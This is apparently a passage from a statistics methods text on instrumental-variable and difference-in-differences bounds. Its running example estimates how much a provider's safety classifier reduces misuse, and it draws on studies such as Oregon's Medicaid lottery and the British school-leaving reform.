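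Evidence from other fields suggests that the range should not be too narrow. *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* cites a comparison in which estimates from instruments with doubtful exclusion exceeded an experimental benchmark by up to 82%. If the estimate in the running example were overstated by 82%, the safeguard's true effect would be −5.5 and the direct effect would be −2.7.

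*How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* found that the instrumental-variable estimate was larger than the ordinary regression estimate in 68 of its 70 designs, with a median ratio of 3.4. In the non-experimental studies, the ratio was larger when the instrument was weaker. Direct effects would produce this pattern if they were common, but publication bias could too, so the comparison cannot show how much direct effects contributed.

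### Recording the range before seeing the results

The analyst should write down the range before anyone compares misuse in the two halves. Lee also has the researcher specify the allowed direct effects in advance. Data from the main rollout cannot contradict the range, but data from a zero-first-stage group can. For instance, the interval for γ in the older-interface accounts is −5.4 to +2.4, which would count against a range of −10 to −6.

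The range should be in misusing accounts per 10,000 reached accounts, over the same period as the outcome. "The email will have a small effect" is too vague to use, and "it will cut misuse by 5%" could refer to everyone reached or only to people who read the email. If the misuse rate is 40 per 10,000, a 5% cut lowers it by 2 if it applies to every reached account, but by only 0.4 if it applies just to the 20% who open the email, assuming they have the same misuse rate as everyone else. These effects would be written as −2 and −0.4.

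It is also important to record who supplied the range and what they based it on. The team that built the classifier may prefer a narrow range because it makes the classifier look more effective. The analyst can ask several people separately, including someone with no stake in the result, and report their ranges before combining them. A record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Range for γ | −3 to +1 per 10,000 reached accounts, in the study week |
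| Routes included | Warning email and curiosity about the new limits |
| Routes excluded | Detector, model and enforcement, which are the same in both halves |
| Supplied by | Two members of the safety staff and one outside researcher, asked separately |
| Evidence | Open rates and the results of two earlier warning emails |
| Date | One week before the rollout |

Readers need to know where a range for γ comes from, even when the analyst also has data. Suppose the experts' prior for γ is the earlier normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. Combining this prior with the older-interface estimate, each weighted by its precision, gives a mean of −1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.9. The safeguard's estimated effect is then −8.2, with an interval of −12.2 to −4.1. The experts' prior alone gives an interval of −12.6 to −4.0, and the older-interface data alone give −14.6 to −0.4.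 Most of the precision in the combined interval therefore comes from the experts' confidence, so a reader who doubts their judgement should rely on the wider interval from the data alone.

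## Bounds that assume only a sign, a proportion or a limit on dependence

An analyst who can't put a numerical range on the direct effect γ may still know something about it. For example, a warning email probably doesn't encourage misuse, even if nobody knows how much it deters. Such weak assumptions usually give bounds on the safeguard's effect instead of a single estimate, and some of the bounds are too wide to be useful.

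### Assuming only the direction of the direct effect

Because β = (ρ − γ)/π, the sign of γ determines on which side of the Wald ratio the safeguard's effect lies. In the running example, where the ratio is −10 per 10,000:

- If the rollout can only deter misuse directly (γ ≤ 0), then β ≥ −10. The safeguard prevents at most 10.
- If the rollout can only add to misuse directly (γ ≥ 0), then β ≤ −10. The safeguard prevents at least 10.

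With an allowance for sampling error, the one-sided 95% limits are −12.4 in the first case and −7.6 in the second.

A rollout with a notice usually fits γ ≤ 0, which is the less helpful case because it limits how much the safeguard could prevent without showing that it prevents anything. If γ were −9, for example, the safeguard would raise misuse by 5. Assuming that the safeguard never raises misuse gives a range of −10 to 0, but the upper end then comes from the assumption and not from the logs. The limit is still useful for rejecting a safeguard. If a classifier is worth using only when it prevents at least 15 per 10,000, the provider can conclude that this one does not prevent enough.

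Assuming γ ≥ 0 is reasonable when the rollout brings a more sensitive detector, or a more capable model that attracts misusers. The assumption is about the sum of all the direct effects, so an analyst may not know the sign if the rollout combines a warning email with a new detector.

### Imperfect instruments

Nevo and Rosen (2012), in *Identification with imperfect instruments*, also restrict a sign, but their assumption is about correlations. Let ε be everything other than the safeguard that affects an account's misuse, including any direct effect of the rollout. They assume that the instrument (the rollout) is correlated with ε in the same direction as the treatment (the safeguard), but less strongly. Their model is linear and assumes that the safeguard has the same effect on every account.

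Clarke and Matta show why this can produce two-sided bounds. The naive comparison has a bias of cov(D, ε)/var(D), and the Wald ratio has a bias of cov(Z, ε)/cov(Z, D). If the two covariances with ε have the same sign and the instrument lowers the treatment, the biases have opposite signs and the true effect lies between the two estimates. If the covariances still have the same sign but the instrument raises the treatment, the biases have the same sign and the bound is one-sided.

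A rollout can bound the safeguard's effect on both sides even though it raises coverage. Suppose covered accounts are riskier than others, as in the running example, and γ ≤ 0. Coverage is then positively correlated with ε and the rollout negatively correlated, which violates the assumption as stated. The analyst can fix this by redefining the instrument as *not* being reached. The Wald ratio stays at −10, the new instrument lowers coverage, and both correlations with ε are positive. The safeguard's effect therefore lies between the Wald ratio (−10) and the naive comparison (+20).

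The upper limit tightens if the analyst assumes that the instrument is less strongly correlated with ε than coverage is. The analyst builds a compound instrument by multiplying the redefined instrument by the standard deviation of coverage, then subtracting the product of coverage and the instrument's standard deviation. If the two correlations with ε were equal, they would cancel and the compound instrument would be valid. If the instrument's correlation is weaker, the resulting estimate is still too high, but by less than the naive comparison. In the running example, this estimate is +8.6, so the bounds are −10 to +8.6.

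These bounds include zero, but equal correlations are an extreme case when a provider assigns the rollout at random. If γ were −3, the rollout's correlation with ε would be about an eighth as strong as coverage's. An analyst who assumes it is at most a quarter as strong would get bounds of −10 to −1.3.

Unlike the sign bounds, the method requires knowing whether, without the safeguard, covered accounts would have misused the system more or less than others. If the always-takers were cautious customers, as in the earlier variant where the naive comparison gave −12, coverage and the rollout would both be negatively correlated with ε. Both estimates would then be too low, and the analyst could conclude only that β is at least −10, which already follows from γ ≤ 0.

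### Assuming a proportion

Let r be the share of the rollout's total effect on misuse that is direct, so that γ = rρ. The modified Wald ratio is:

β = (1 − r)ρ/π

If 30% of the rollout's effect is direct (r = 0.3), the safeguard's effect is 0.7 × (−10) = −7 per 10,000, with a 95% interval of −9.0 to −5.0. If r is between 0 and 0.5, the estimate is between −10 and −5. A negative r means the rollout directly raises misuse while lowering it overall. With r = −0.2, γ is +1.2 and the safeguard's effect is −12.

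A fixed proportion shrinks the estimate and its standard error by the same factor, so the estimate stays about seven standard errors from zero for every r below 1. An analyst who assumes that less than all of the effect is direct has therefore already assumed that the safeguard reduces misuse, and can use the proportion only to help estimate the size of the reduction.

#### China's one-child policy

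Zeng, Li and Ding (2020), in *Is being an only child harmful to psychological health?*, used a proportion to test their results. Their data covered 4,278 people aged 16 to 31, and their instrument was how strictly each person's province of birth enforced the one-child policy. Enforcement could have affected children in other ways, such as by changing divorce rates. Assuming it did not, city residents who were only children scored about 0.3 to 0.5 points lower on five-point scales of confidence, anxiety and desperation, where higher scores mean better health.

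The researchers then let the direct share vary from −0.5 to 0.5. For confidence among urban men, one of their clearest results, the estimate stayed significantly negative only while the share was below 0.1, so even a small direct effect of enforcement would make this result inconclusive.

Zeng and colleagues define r slightly differently, as the direct effect divided by the sum of the direct effect and the full effect of being an only child, or γ/(γ + β) in the present notation. The reduced form contains πβ rather than β, because enforcement does not change every family's decision. With their definition, an r of 0.3 would give −5.8 in the running example instead of −7. They also fix the size of the direct effect in their model and calculate r from it, which is why significance can disappear as r grows.

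#### When a proportion is easier to defend than an amount

Suppose an earlier experiment found that a notice accounted for 1.5 of a total reduction of 6, or a quarter. The provider repeats the rollout in a country where misuse is twice as common, and finds a reduced form of −12 with the same first stage. Assuming that the notice again accounts for 1.5 gives (−12 + 1.5)/0.60 = −17.5, while assuming that it again accounts for a quarter gives 0.75 × (−20) = −15. The proportion is easier to defend if the notice and the classifier each stop a certain share of would-be misusers. Using a proportion also helps when the outcome is a score whose units mean little to the experts.

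If the provider improves the classifier but sends the same notice, assuming a fixed amount for the notice's effect is easier to defend than assuming a fixed proportion of the total. The total effect grows while the notice's effect probably stays about the same, so the notice's share falls. Assuming a proportion also fails when the two effects have opposite signs. If a new detector adds 3 to recorded misuse and the safeguard removes 3, the total effect ρ is zero, and no value of the proportion r can recover either effect.

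Masten and Poirier (2020), in *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models*, advise against judging the size of direct effects relative to the reduced form, which is common in published work. One problem is that the reduced form already includes the direct effect. A seemingly cautious limit, such as "at most half of the total", allows only a tiny direct effect if the total is small.

### One direct effect for every compliance type

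Another approach is to assume that the direct effect is the same for always-takers, compliers and never-takers, without specifying its size. This links compliers to two groups whose misuse rates can be calculated from the logs, never-takers in the reached half and always-takers in the unreached half.

In the running example, never-takers have a misuse rate of 26 in the reached half, so their rate in the unreached half must be 26 − γ. Removing them from the uncovered accounts in the unreached half leaves compliers with a rate of 32 + 0.5γ. If the rollout reached these compliers without covering them, their rate would be 32 + 1.5γ. A rate can't be negative, so γ is at least −21.3. If compliers were covered without being reached, their rate would be 22 − 1.17γ, so γ is at most 18.9. The safeguard's effect then lies between −41.4 and +25.6 per 10,000, a range too wide to show whether it works.

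Ichino, Mealli and Viviens (2026), in *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?*, add an assumption that turns such a range into an estimate. Dutch teachers recommend a secondary-school track for each pupil and can upgrade the recommendation if the pupil's test score reaches a cutoff. The researchers compare pupils at the cutoff with those one point below it. Exclusion would fail if a good score also made pupils more confident, or led their parents to push for a harder track later.

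The extra assumption, principal ignorability, is that compliers and never-takers with the same recorded traits would have the same outcomes without the treatment. The analyst can then estimate the direct effect by comparing never-takers above the cutoff with similar untreated pupils below it. In one track, the estimate for the 2016 cohort was 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5. In that track, across both cohorts, reaching the cutoff raised the chance of completing a harder track by only 7.7 points, so the direct effect there could be substantial.

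Assuming principal ignorability in the running example, without using any traits, means repeating the earlier mistake of comparing uncovered accounts in the two halves, which shrank the safeguard's estimated effect to −3.3.

Recorded traits can correct the comparison if they explain why compliers misuse the system more than never-takers. Suppose that half of never-takers but only a quarter of compliers are business accounts, and that the misuse rate among uncovered accounts in the unreached half is 14 for business accounts and 38 for personal ones. Weighting these two rates equally, to match the never-takers, gives 26. This equals the never-takers' rate in the reached half, so the estimated direct effect is zero and the safeguard's effect returns to −10. An analyst can't check from the logs whether the recorded traits are sufficient, and Ichino and colleagues acknowledge that principal ignorability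 is as debatable as exclusion.

Their main conclusion hardly changed when they replaced exclusion with these assumptions. Seeing test scores still led teachers to upgrade at least about 6% of the pupils who would complete a harder track only if a teacher recommended it. But this figure describes the effect of test scores on recommendations, which corresponds to the effect of a rollout on coverage. An estimate of a safeguard's effect on misuse might not be as stable.

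### Allowing for defiers

The bounds by type assume there are no defiers, meaning accounts that would lose coverage because the rollout reached them. *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (Diegert, Masten and Poirier, 2026) allows any number of defiers and lets the safeguard affect each account differently. Its method requires either random assignment or exclusion to hold, and lets the analyst relax the other gradually. It bounds the average effect over all accounts, not the effect on compliers.

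For each level of coverage, the method compares the misuse rate that the reached accounts would have with the rate that the unreached accounts would have. With both random assignment and exclusion, the two rates are equal. The analyst chooses one of three ways to limit the difference:

- A cap on the difference between the rates, such as 3 per 10,000.
- A cap on the ratio. A limit of 1.1 would allow a rate of 40 in the unreached half to become anything from about 36 to 44 in the reached half.
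- A cap on how well potential misuse predicts whether the rollout reached an account. If the rollout reaches half of all accounts, a cap of 5 percentage points means that it reached between 45% and 55% of the accounts that would misuse the system at that level of coverage.

The computer then finds the smallest and largest average effects that fit both the limit and the logs. All the restrictions are linear, so this is a linear program, which software solves quickly.

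Diegert and colleagues tried the method on a study that used opening-weekend weather as an instrument to test whether a large opening audience draws more people to a film later. Assuming exclusion, the data showed a positive effect, but relatively small departures from that assumption were enough to undermine the conclusion.

For rare misuse, the bounds are extremely wide from the start because the unobserved misuse rates could take any value, as was true of the earlier bounds on the average effect over all accounts. The table shows the results for the running example. The last row also caps the misuse rate of accounts in the condition where nobody observes them, a restriction that is not part of the published method.

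| Assumption | Average effect over all accounts, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | −3,998 to +6,002 |
| Random assignment and exclusion | −1,001 to +2,999 |
| Random assignment, with rates differing by at most 3 | −1,004 to +3,002 |
| Random assignment and exclusion, with unobserved rates of at most 200 | −21 to +59 |

Relaxing exclusion by 3 per 10,000 makes almost no difference here, because nearly all of the bounds' width comes from the missing outcomes. With random assignment and exclusion, the width is the share of uncovered accounts in the reached half plus the share of covered accounts in the other half, or 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. Even if coverage were 99% in one half and 1% in the other, the bounds would span 200 per 10,000, five times the misuse rate of 40 per 10,000. The method works better for common outcomes, such as whether an account ever gets a refusal.

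### When several instruments disagree

A single instrument can't reveal a small direct effect, but several can contradict one another. Suppose the provider made its random split separately in two regions of a million accounts each:

| Region | First stage (π) | Reduced form (ρ) | Wald ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.80 | −10 | −12.5 |
| South | 0.40 | −2 | −5 |
| Both | 0.60 | −6 | −10 |

The regional ratios differ by 7.5, a little over two standard errors. If the difference is real, either the safeguard's effect differs between the regions or the rollout directly affects misuse in at least one of them. Economists usually check this with a test of overidentifying restrictions, which can show that the instruments give conflicting estimates but not what to report when they do.

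Masten and Poirier propose looking for the smallest direct effects that would make the instruments give the same β. If the South has no direct effect, β is −5 and the North's direct effect must be −6. If the North has none, β is −12.5 and the South's must be +3. Combinations in between also work, such as −2 in the North and +2 in the South, which give β = −10. Masten and Poirier call the set of these minimal combinations the *falsification frontier*. When only one region has a direct effect, it must be larger in the North because the North's first stage is stronger, so a given direct effect changes its ratio less.

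The *falsification adaptive set* contains every value of β on this frontier. With one treatment, it runs from the smallest to the largest single-instrument estimate, here −12.5 to −5. Unlike the union interval, it doesn't require the analyst to choose a range for γ. If the instruments agree, it shrinks to the ordinary estimate. Adding the regions' sampling errors at each end would widen it to about −15.5 to +1.0.

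#### Why the set can miss the true effect

*The Generalized Falsification Adaptive Set for Violations of the Exclusion Restriction* (Apfel and Windmeijer, 2022) shows that the set is certain to contain the true effect if at least one instrument is valid and changes the treatment, provided the analyst treats the invalid ones correctly. It also contains the true effect if direct effects push the estimates in opposite directions. But a provider often sends the same notice or installs the same detector everywhere, which can push every estimate in the same direction.

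A safeguard effect of −20, well outside the adaptive set, would produce the figures in the table if the direct effect were +6 in both regions. A more sensitive detector could cause a positive direct effect like this. If the direct effect could only be to deter misuse in both regions, β would have to be at least −5, the upper end of the set. Matching ratios in the two regions would not rule out direct effects either, because the ratios would have the same bias if both regions had the same first stage and the same email.

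Apfel and Windmeijer also distinguish two kinds of invalid instrument. An instrument that directly affects the outcome should be included as a control, but one that is influenced by unmeasured causes of the outcome should be left out, as when safety staff move accounts to an earlier wave because misuse on those accounts has just spiked. The choice matters when instruments are correlated, and the wrong choice can produce a set that excludes the true effect. Their generalized set combines the results from every way of including or leaving out the invalid instruments, for analysts who don't know which kind they have. In the two-region example, the choice makes no difference because the separate random splits are uncorrelated once the analyst adjusts for region.

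#### Different effects in different places

Estimates may also differ across regions or waves because the safeguard works better in some than in others. Masten and Poirier's simple formula assumes a constant effect, and they note that when the effect varies, instruments can give different estimates even if exclusion holds for all of them. The safeguard might lower misuse by 12.5 among the North's compliers and by 5 among the South's. Both regional ratios would then be correct, with no direct effect needed to explain the gap, and the pooled ratio of −10 would be their average, weighted by the number of compliers.

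This is a likely explanation for waves, since a provider may start with accounts that differ from later ones in risk or software. The analyst can compare the two regions' misuse rates among compliers in the absence of the safeguard. If the North's rate is two and a half times the South's, the same percentage reduction in both regions would explain the whole difference. A zero-first-stage group in each region would allow a more direct check.

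### Choosing a method

The results below are for the running example, per 10,000 accounts, and leave out sampling error. The adaptive set uses the two regions.

| Method | What it assumes | What it returns | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, γ ≤ 0 | The rollout can only deter misuse directly | β ≥ −10 | To test whether the safeguard could prevent enough to justify its cost |
| Sign, γ ≥ 0 | The rollout can only add to misuse directly | β ≤ −10 | When the main worry is a better detector or a more capable model |
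| Imperfect instrument | γ ≤ 0, covered accounts are riskier, the rollout has the weaker correlation with other causes of misuse, and the effect is constant | −10 to +8.6 | When staff clearly chose risky accounts for coverage |
| Proportion | A known share of the total effect is direct, here 30% | −7 | When earlier rollouts show how the effect divides |
| Common direct effect | Every compliance type has the same γ | −41.4 to +25.6 | As a starting point for stronger assumptions |
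| Common direct effect with principal ignorability | Compliers and never-takers would also misuse the system equally when uncovered | −3.3 with no recorded traits | When recorded traits predict misuse well |
| Limit on dependence | Random assignment, with a cap of 3 on the direct effect, but defiers allowed | −1,004 to +3,002, over all accounts | When the rollout may remove coverage from some accounts and the outcome is common |
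| Falsification adaptive set | A constant effect and at least one valid instrument | −12.5 to −5 | When several rollouts disagree and at least one probably has no direct effect |

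## Rollouts in waves: difference-in-differences ratios

Most of the calculations so far rely on a random split. A provider may instead release a safeguard in waves, which are groups of accounts that the rollout reaches on the same date. It may choose their order for practical reasons, and might begin with a few cooperative customers who will report faults. The waves then usually have different misuse rates from the start, which biases a direct comparison between them. An analyst can compare how much misuse and coverage change in each wave instead.

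### The Wald-DID

Suppose the provider in the running example reached the riskier million accounts first instead of randomising. The "after" figures come from a week when the rollout had reached only this early wave.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse per 10,000, early wave | 44 | 36 | −8 |
| Misuse per 10,000, later wave | 38 | 36 | −2 |
| Coverage, early wave | 10% | 72% | +62 points |
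| Coverage, later wave | 10% | 12% | +2 points |

In the second week, both waves have a misuse rate of 36, so a Wald ratio for that week alone is 0/0.60 = 0, and the safeguard appears useless. Following only the early wave gives −8/0.62 = −12.9, which credits the safeguard with a decline that also happened where the rollout had not arrived. Subtracting the later wave's change from the early wave's change avoids both errors:

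ρ = (36 − 44) − (36 − 38) = −6

π = (0.72 − 0.10) − (0.12 − 0.10) = 0.60

ρ/π = −10 per 10,000

This ratio of two differences in changes is called the Wald-DID (difference-in-differences). It uses four misuse rates instead of two, so it is noisier than the ratio from a random split. If the four rates are independent, the 95% interval is about −14 to −6, compared with −12.8 to −7.2 for the random split. The interval is narrower if the same accounts tend to misuse the system in both weeks.

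### What the Wald-DID assumes

Miyaji (2026), in *Instrumented Difference-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, gives conditions under which the ratio equals the safeguard's average effect on compliers in the reached wave. The main ones are:

- Parallel trends in misuse: without the rollout, misuse would have changed by the same amount in both waves, so the early wave would have gone from 44 to 42.
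- Parallel trends in coverage: without the rollout, coverage would have grown equally, taking the early wave to 12%.
- No anticipation: accounts do not change their coverage before the rollout reaches them. A customer who reads the schedule and asks for the safeguard early would violate this.
- Monotonicity and exclusion, as for the ordinary Wald ratio.

Miyaji also assumes that misuse depends only on current coverage. This would fail if someone the classifier refused last month stayed away after their account's coverage lapsed.

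Under these conditions, the rollout reduced the early wave's misuse from 42 to 36 and raised its coverage from 12% to 72%. The whole reduction of 6 comes from the compliers, who make up 60% of accounts, so the average effect among compliers is again −6 / 0.60 = −10.

This method assumes parallel trends instead of random assignment, and that assumption can fail badly if the provider chose the early wave because its misuse had just spiked. Suppose the usual rate in that wave was 41 and the rise to 44 was temporary. Without the rollout, misuse would have dropped back to 41 and then fallen to 39 with the general decline of 2. The safeguard's effect would be (36 − 39)/0.60 = −5, half the Wald-DID estimate.

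The assumption also depends on the scale of measurement. The later wave fell from 38 to 36, or 5.3%. The same percentage fall would have taken the early wave from 44 to 41.7, instead of the 42 implied by an equal absolute fall, and the estimate would then be −9.5. The difference is small here, but it grows when the waves' starting levels are further apart or misuse changes quickly.

### If the safeguard's effect changes over time

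The Wald-DID gives a local average treatment effect only if, in addition to parallel trends, the treatment's effect is stable over time and the same in both groups. This is a 2018 result by the economists Clément de Chaisemartin and Xavier D'Haultfœuille, as summarised by Picchetti (2026) in *Design-Based Inference for Fuzzy Difference-in-Differences*.

Always-takers are one source of the problem. Suppose the early wave's always-takers are accounts that worried the provider's safety staff, with a misuse rate of 130, while the later wave's are cautious customers with a rate of 2. Between the two weeks, the provider improves the classifier, which cuts misuse by 15% among accounts that already had it. The early always-takers' rate falls by 19.5 and the later ones' by 0.3. Because always-takers are a tenth of each wave, ρ falls by 1.92 and the Wald-DID by 3.2, although the rollout did not affect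 these accounts.

Miyaji replies that de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille need stable effects because of how they define parallel trends. They assume parallel trends in the misuse that would occur if nobody had the safeguard. The logs contain no data on always-takers without the safeguard, so the analyst has to assume that its effect on them stays constant. Miyaji instead assumes parallel trends in the misuse that would occur if the rollout had not arrived. Always-takers would still have the safeguard in that case, so the analyst needs no separate assumption about its effect on them.

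The classifier update in the example would also violate Miyaji's version, because it makes misuse fall faster in the early wave even without the rollout. The advantage of Miyaji's version is that an analyst can examine the same trends in the weeks before the rollout. Picchetti points out that always-takers already have coverage at the start, so the analyst can identify and drop them. Dropping them doesn't remove anything the ratio was meant to measure, because the ratio describes only compliers.

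### Picchetti's decomposition

Picchetti treats each account's potential misuse and coverage as fixed, and only the rollout order as a matter of chance. Accounts may have different, unknown probabilities of being in the early wave. The Wald-DID then equals the average effect on compliers, with more weight on those likelier to be reached early, plus three contamination terms:

ρ/π − β = (switchers + always-takers + trends)/π

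Switchers are accounts that gain coverage between the two periods whether or not the rollout reaches them, like the 2% in the later wave. The table illustrates each term on its own, with π at 0.60.

| Term | Example | Change in the Wald-DID |
|---|---|---|
| Switchers | They are 5% of the early wave and 2% of the later one, and the safeguard lowers their misuse by 50, compared with 10 for compliers | −2.0 |
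| Always-takers | The classifier update lowers their misuse by 19.5 in the early wave and 0.3 in the later one | −3.2 |
| Trends | Without the safeguard, misuse would have fallen by 2.2 in the early wave and 1.8 in the later one | −0.7 |

Each term is the covariance between an account's probability of being in the early wave and the quantity in question, divided by the product of the two waves' shares of all accounts. For the trends in the last row, suppose half of all accounts have a 60% chance of being in the early wave and a trend of −3, while the rest have a 40% chance and a trend of −1. The covariance is −0.1, and dividing it by 0.5 × 0.5 gives −0.4, which is the early wave's average trend (−2.2) minus the late wave's (−1.8).

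If the order is fully random, every account has the same probability, so all three covariances are zero. The ratio is then not biased by differences in how switchers respond, changes in effects over time or differences in trends. Chance differences between the waves remain, but the standard error accounts for them. Without full randomisation, the terms can still cancel out, but an analyst would rarely have reason to expect that. In one of Picchetti's simulations, units that were more likely to be reached early had different trends, and the Wald-DID was centred on 2.56 when the true effect on compliers was 1.25.

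#### The Oregon lottery

Picchetti's application is a real case in which the probabilities are known. In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to decide who could apply for Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes. The state drew individuals but let everyone in a winner's household apply, so larger households had better odds. The selection rate was 34% for people who were the only members of their households on the waiting list and 89% for those in households with three members on it.

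Selection raised enrolment by 24 percentage points. The table gives the estimated effect of Medicaid on emergency-department visits per year among compliers. The standard errors are all about 0.08.

| | Ignoring household size | Comparing within household sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Period after the lottery only | −0.03 | 0.25 |
| Change over time | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Larger households used emergency departments less even before the lottery. Ignoring household size therefore hides the effect in the first row, much as comparing the two waves in one week gave zero. Comparing changes in visits almost removes the problem, because household size was strongly related to the number of visits but only weakly to the change in that number. The opposite is true when a provider chooses the early wave because of a recent spike.

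Among households of the same size, selection was random, so both rows estimate the same effect and the only reason to use changes is to improve precision. A provider that randomises within regions likewise does not need to assume parallel trends.

#### Bounding the contamination

When the probabilities are unknown, Picchetti suggests setting a limit on the contamination in the reduced form. A direct effect of the rollout adds to that limit. If the trends in the running example could differ by up to 1 per 10,000 and the direct effect could be up to 2 per 10,000 in either direction, the total is 3. The safeguard's effect then lies between (−6 − 3)/0.60 = −15 and (−6 + 3)/0.60 = −5, before accounting for sampling error. The total would have to reach about 3.6 to make the result statistically insignificant.

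When switchers contaminate the first stage, this affects how large the safeguard's effect appears but not whether the analyst can reject an effect of zero. Picchetti's confidence sets for these limits build on an Anderson–Rubin test, which also works when the rollout barely changes coverage.

### An effect for each wave and period

With many waves, Miyaji estimates a separate effect for each wave in each period after the rollout reaches it. For wave w in week t, the calculation has three steps:

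1. Take the change in misuse in wave w from the last week before the rollout reached it to week t.
2. Subtract the change over the same weeks among accounts that the rollout has not reached by week t.
3. Divide by the same difference in changes for coverage.

The result is the average effect on wave w's compliers in week t, which can vary freely between waves and weeks. The comparison accounts can be a group that the rollout never reaches, or all the waves that it hasn't reached yet. The second option leaves no comparison accounts once the rollout reaches the last wave. A provider that wants to measure effects several months into the rollout therefore needs to withhold the safeguard from some accounts for that long, which has the ethical drawbacks of any delay.

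The analyst can average these estimates into one figure, for example weighting each by its share of compliers. Miyaji recommends choosing weights that suit the question. A provider interested in total misuse prevented might weight by the number of compliers, while one interested in lasting effects might average only the later weeks.

A stronger version of parallel trends can make the estimates more precise. *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (Chen, Sant'Anna and Xie, 2025) distinguishes an assumption that covers only the periods after treatment from one that covers every period and group. Under the second, the analyst can use all the earlier weeks and all the waiting waves, giving more weight to the more informative ones. In the paper's reanalysis of data on hospital patients' medical expenses, other estimators would often have needed samples at least 30% larger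 to be as precise. But under the second assumption, a difference in trends long before the rollout can also bias the result.

### Why one pooled regression can mislead

Researchers often estimate a single effect from all waves with a two-way fixed-effects regression, which includes a separate term for each account and each period and uses the rollout as an instrument for coverage. Miyaji (2024), in *Two-way fixed effects instrumental variable regressions in staggered DID-IV designs*, proves that the result is a weighted average of every two-group Wald-DID the data allow. Some of these Wald-DIDs use waves that the rollout has already reached as the comparison group.

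A small example shows the harm this can do. Suppose two equally large waves each have 60% compliers, and misuse would otherwise be constant. The safeguard lowers compliers' misuse by 5 in its first week and by 15 in its second, perhaps because people need several refusals before they give up.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | Not reached | −5 | −15 |
| Wave 2 | Not reached | Not reached | −5 |

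From week 1 to week 2, wave 1 changes while wave 2 does not, and the Wald-DID correctly gives −5. From week 2 to week 3, the regression uses wave 1 as the comparison group for wave 2. Misuse falls by 3 per 10,000 accounts in wave 2, but by a further 6 in wave 1 as the safeguard's effect there grows. Wave 2's change minus wave 1's is +3, and dividing by 0.60 gives +5. The pooled regression averages −5 and +5 and gives an estimated effect of zero.

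The estimate is a weighted sum of the three true effects, 1 × (−5) − ½ × (−15) + ½ × (−5) = 0. Wave 1's second week has a negative weight, so a larger reduction in misuse that week makes the safeguard look less effective. If the effect that week were −20, the estimate would be +2.5, which would wrongly suggest that the safeguard raises misuse.

The problem disappears if the rollout's effects on coverage and misuse stay constant within each wave once the rollout reaches it. Effects that change over time can still cause the problem even if they follow the same path in every wave, as they do in the example. Even with constant effects, the weights can be odd because they depend partly on when each wave starts.

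Miyaji's 2026 paper gives a real example. Britain raised the school-leaving age from 14 to 15 in 1947, and Northern Ireland followed in 1957. A pooled regression implies that a year of schooling changes log earnings by −0.009, almost nothing. But that regression uses Northern Ireland's post-1957 pupils in comparisons where both places had already adopted the reform. Dropping those years and estimating the effect separately for each British cohort gives an average of 0.240.

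The true return to schooling remains uncertain. Adjusting for age lowers the estimate to 0.164, with a 95% interval of −0.012 to 0.340. Parliament passed the reform in 1944, so pupils could have reacted before it took effect. When Miyaji allows them to react one or three years early, the estimates without the age adjustment fall close to zero.

### Adding a third difference

If misuse trends differ between waves, researchers may be able to estimate the difference from a group that cannot get the safeguard. *Triple Instrumented Difference-in-Differences* (Miyaji, 2025) formalises this approach. One of its examples is a US programme to reduce nitrogen oxide emissions that applied only in certain states and only in summer. Researchers could use the winter months to see how participating and other states differed for reasons unrelated to the programme.

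A provider could use older-interface accounts in the same way. Suppose each wave includes some of them, in addition to the accounts in the first table. Their misuse falls from 41 to 38 in the early wave's regions and from 40 to 38.5 in the later wave's. The difference in changes is −1.5, and their coverage stays at zero. The triple Wald-DID subtracts these differences from those for the main accounts:

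(−6 − (−1.5))/(0.60 − 0) = −7.5 per 10,000

This replaces the assumption of parallel trends between the waves with what Miyaji calls common acceleration: without the rollout, the gap between the two waves' trends would have been the same for both kinds of account. This assumption could fail if, for instance, a fraud campaign in the early regions used only the newer interface.

Miyaji still assumes exclusion, but the calculation can also remove a direct effect. If the provider sends its notice to older-interface accounts when the rollout reaches their region, the −1.5 includes the notice's effect on them. Subtracting the −1.5 then corrects the ratio if the notice affects both kinds of account equally, the same condition as for the zero-first-stage groups earlier. If only the main accounts get the notice, the triple difference removes the gap in trends but leaves the whole direct effect in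 the estimate.

### Direct effects that change over time

The correction for a direct effect works separately for each wave and period:

β(w, t) = (ρ(w, t) − γ(w, t))/π(w, t)

One range for γ may not suit every week, since people forget notices and lose interest in testing new limits. Suppose the safeguard always lowers compliers' misuse by 8 and coverage always differs by 0.60, but the effect of a warning email fades:

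| Week after the rollout | Direct effect (γ) | Reduced form (ρ) | Wald-DID | True effect (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −7.8 | −13.0 | −8 |
| 2 | −2 | −6.8 | −11.3 | −8 |
| 3 | −1 | −5.8 | −9.7 | −8 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −5.3 | −8.8 | −8 |

The estimate shrinks by about a third in four weeks, even though the classifier works as well as it did on the first day. An analyst could easily conclude that users are finding ways round the safeguard, and the provider might then spend months strengthening the classifier unnecessarily.

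Misuse among accounts that the rollout reaches but cannot cover helps distinguish the two explanations. If the email is responsible, misuse in these accounts should drop by about 3 and then recover. If people are learning to evade the classifier, misuse in these accounts should not change, while red-teamers or reviewers should find more successful workarounds in covered accounts.

A constant direct effect can produce the same pattern when coverage grows. Suppose γ stays at −3, but only 30% of accounts gain coverage in the first week because the others have not yet updated their software. The Wald-DID is then −18 in the first week and −13 once coverage reaches 60%. The accounts that update late may also respond differently to the safeguard, which would change β.

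Fading notices also bias a pooled regression. When an early wave's direct effect fades from −3 to −0.5, misuse in that wave rises by 2.5. If the regression uses that wave as a comparison group for a later one, the rise makes the later wave's estimate too negative by 2.5/0.60, or 4.2.

### Which announcements cancel

As with a random split, an announcement cancels out of the Wald-DID if it changes misuse by the same amount in both groups.

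| Announcement | Does its effect cancel? |
|---|---|
| A public post that every wave can read on the same day | Yes, if the waves react equally |
| An email to each wave when the rollout reaches it | No, it is part of γ |
| An email to each wave a week in advance | Only if the baseline follows the email and its effect stays constant |
| A public schedule with a date for each wave | Not fully, because each wave may react to its own date |

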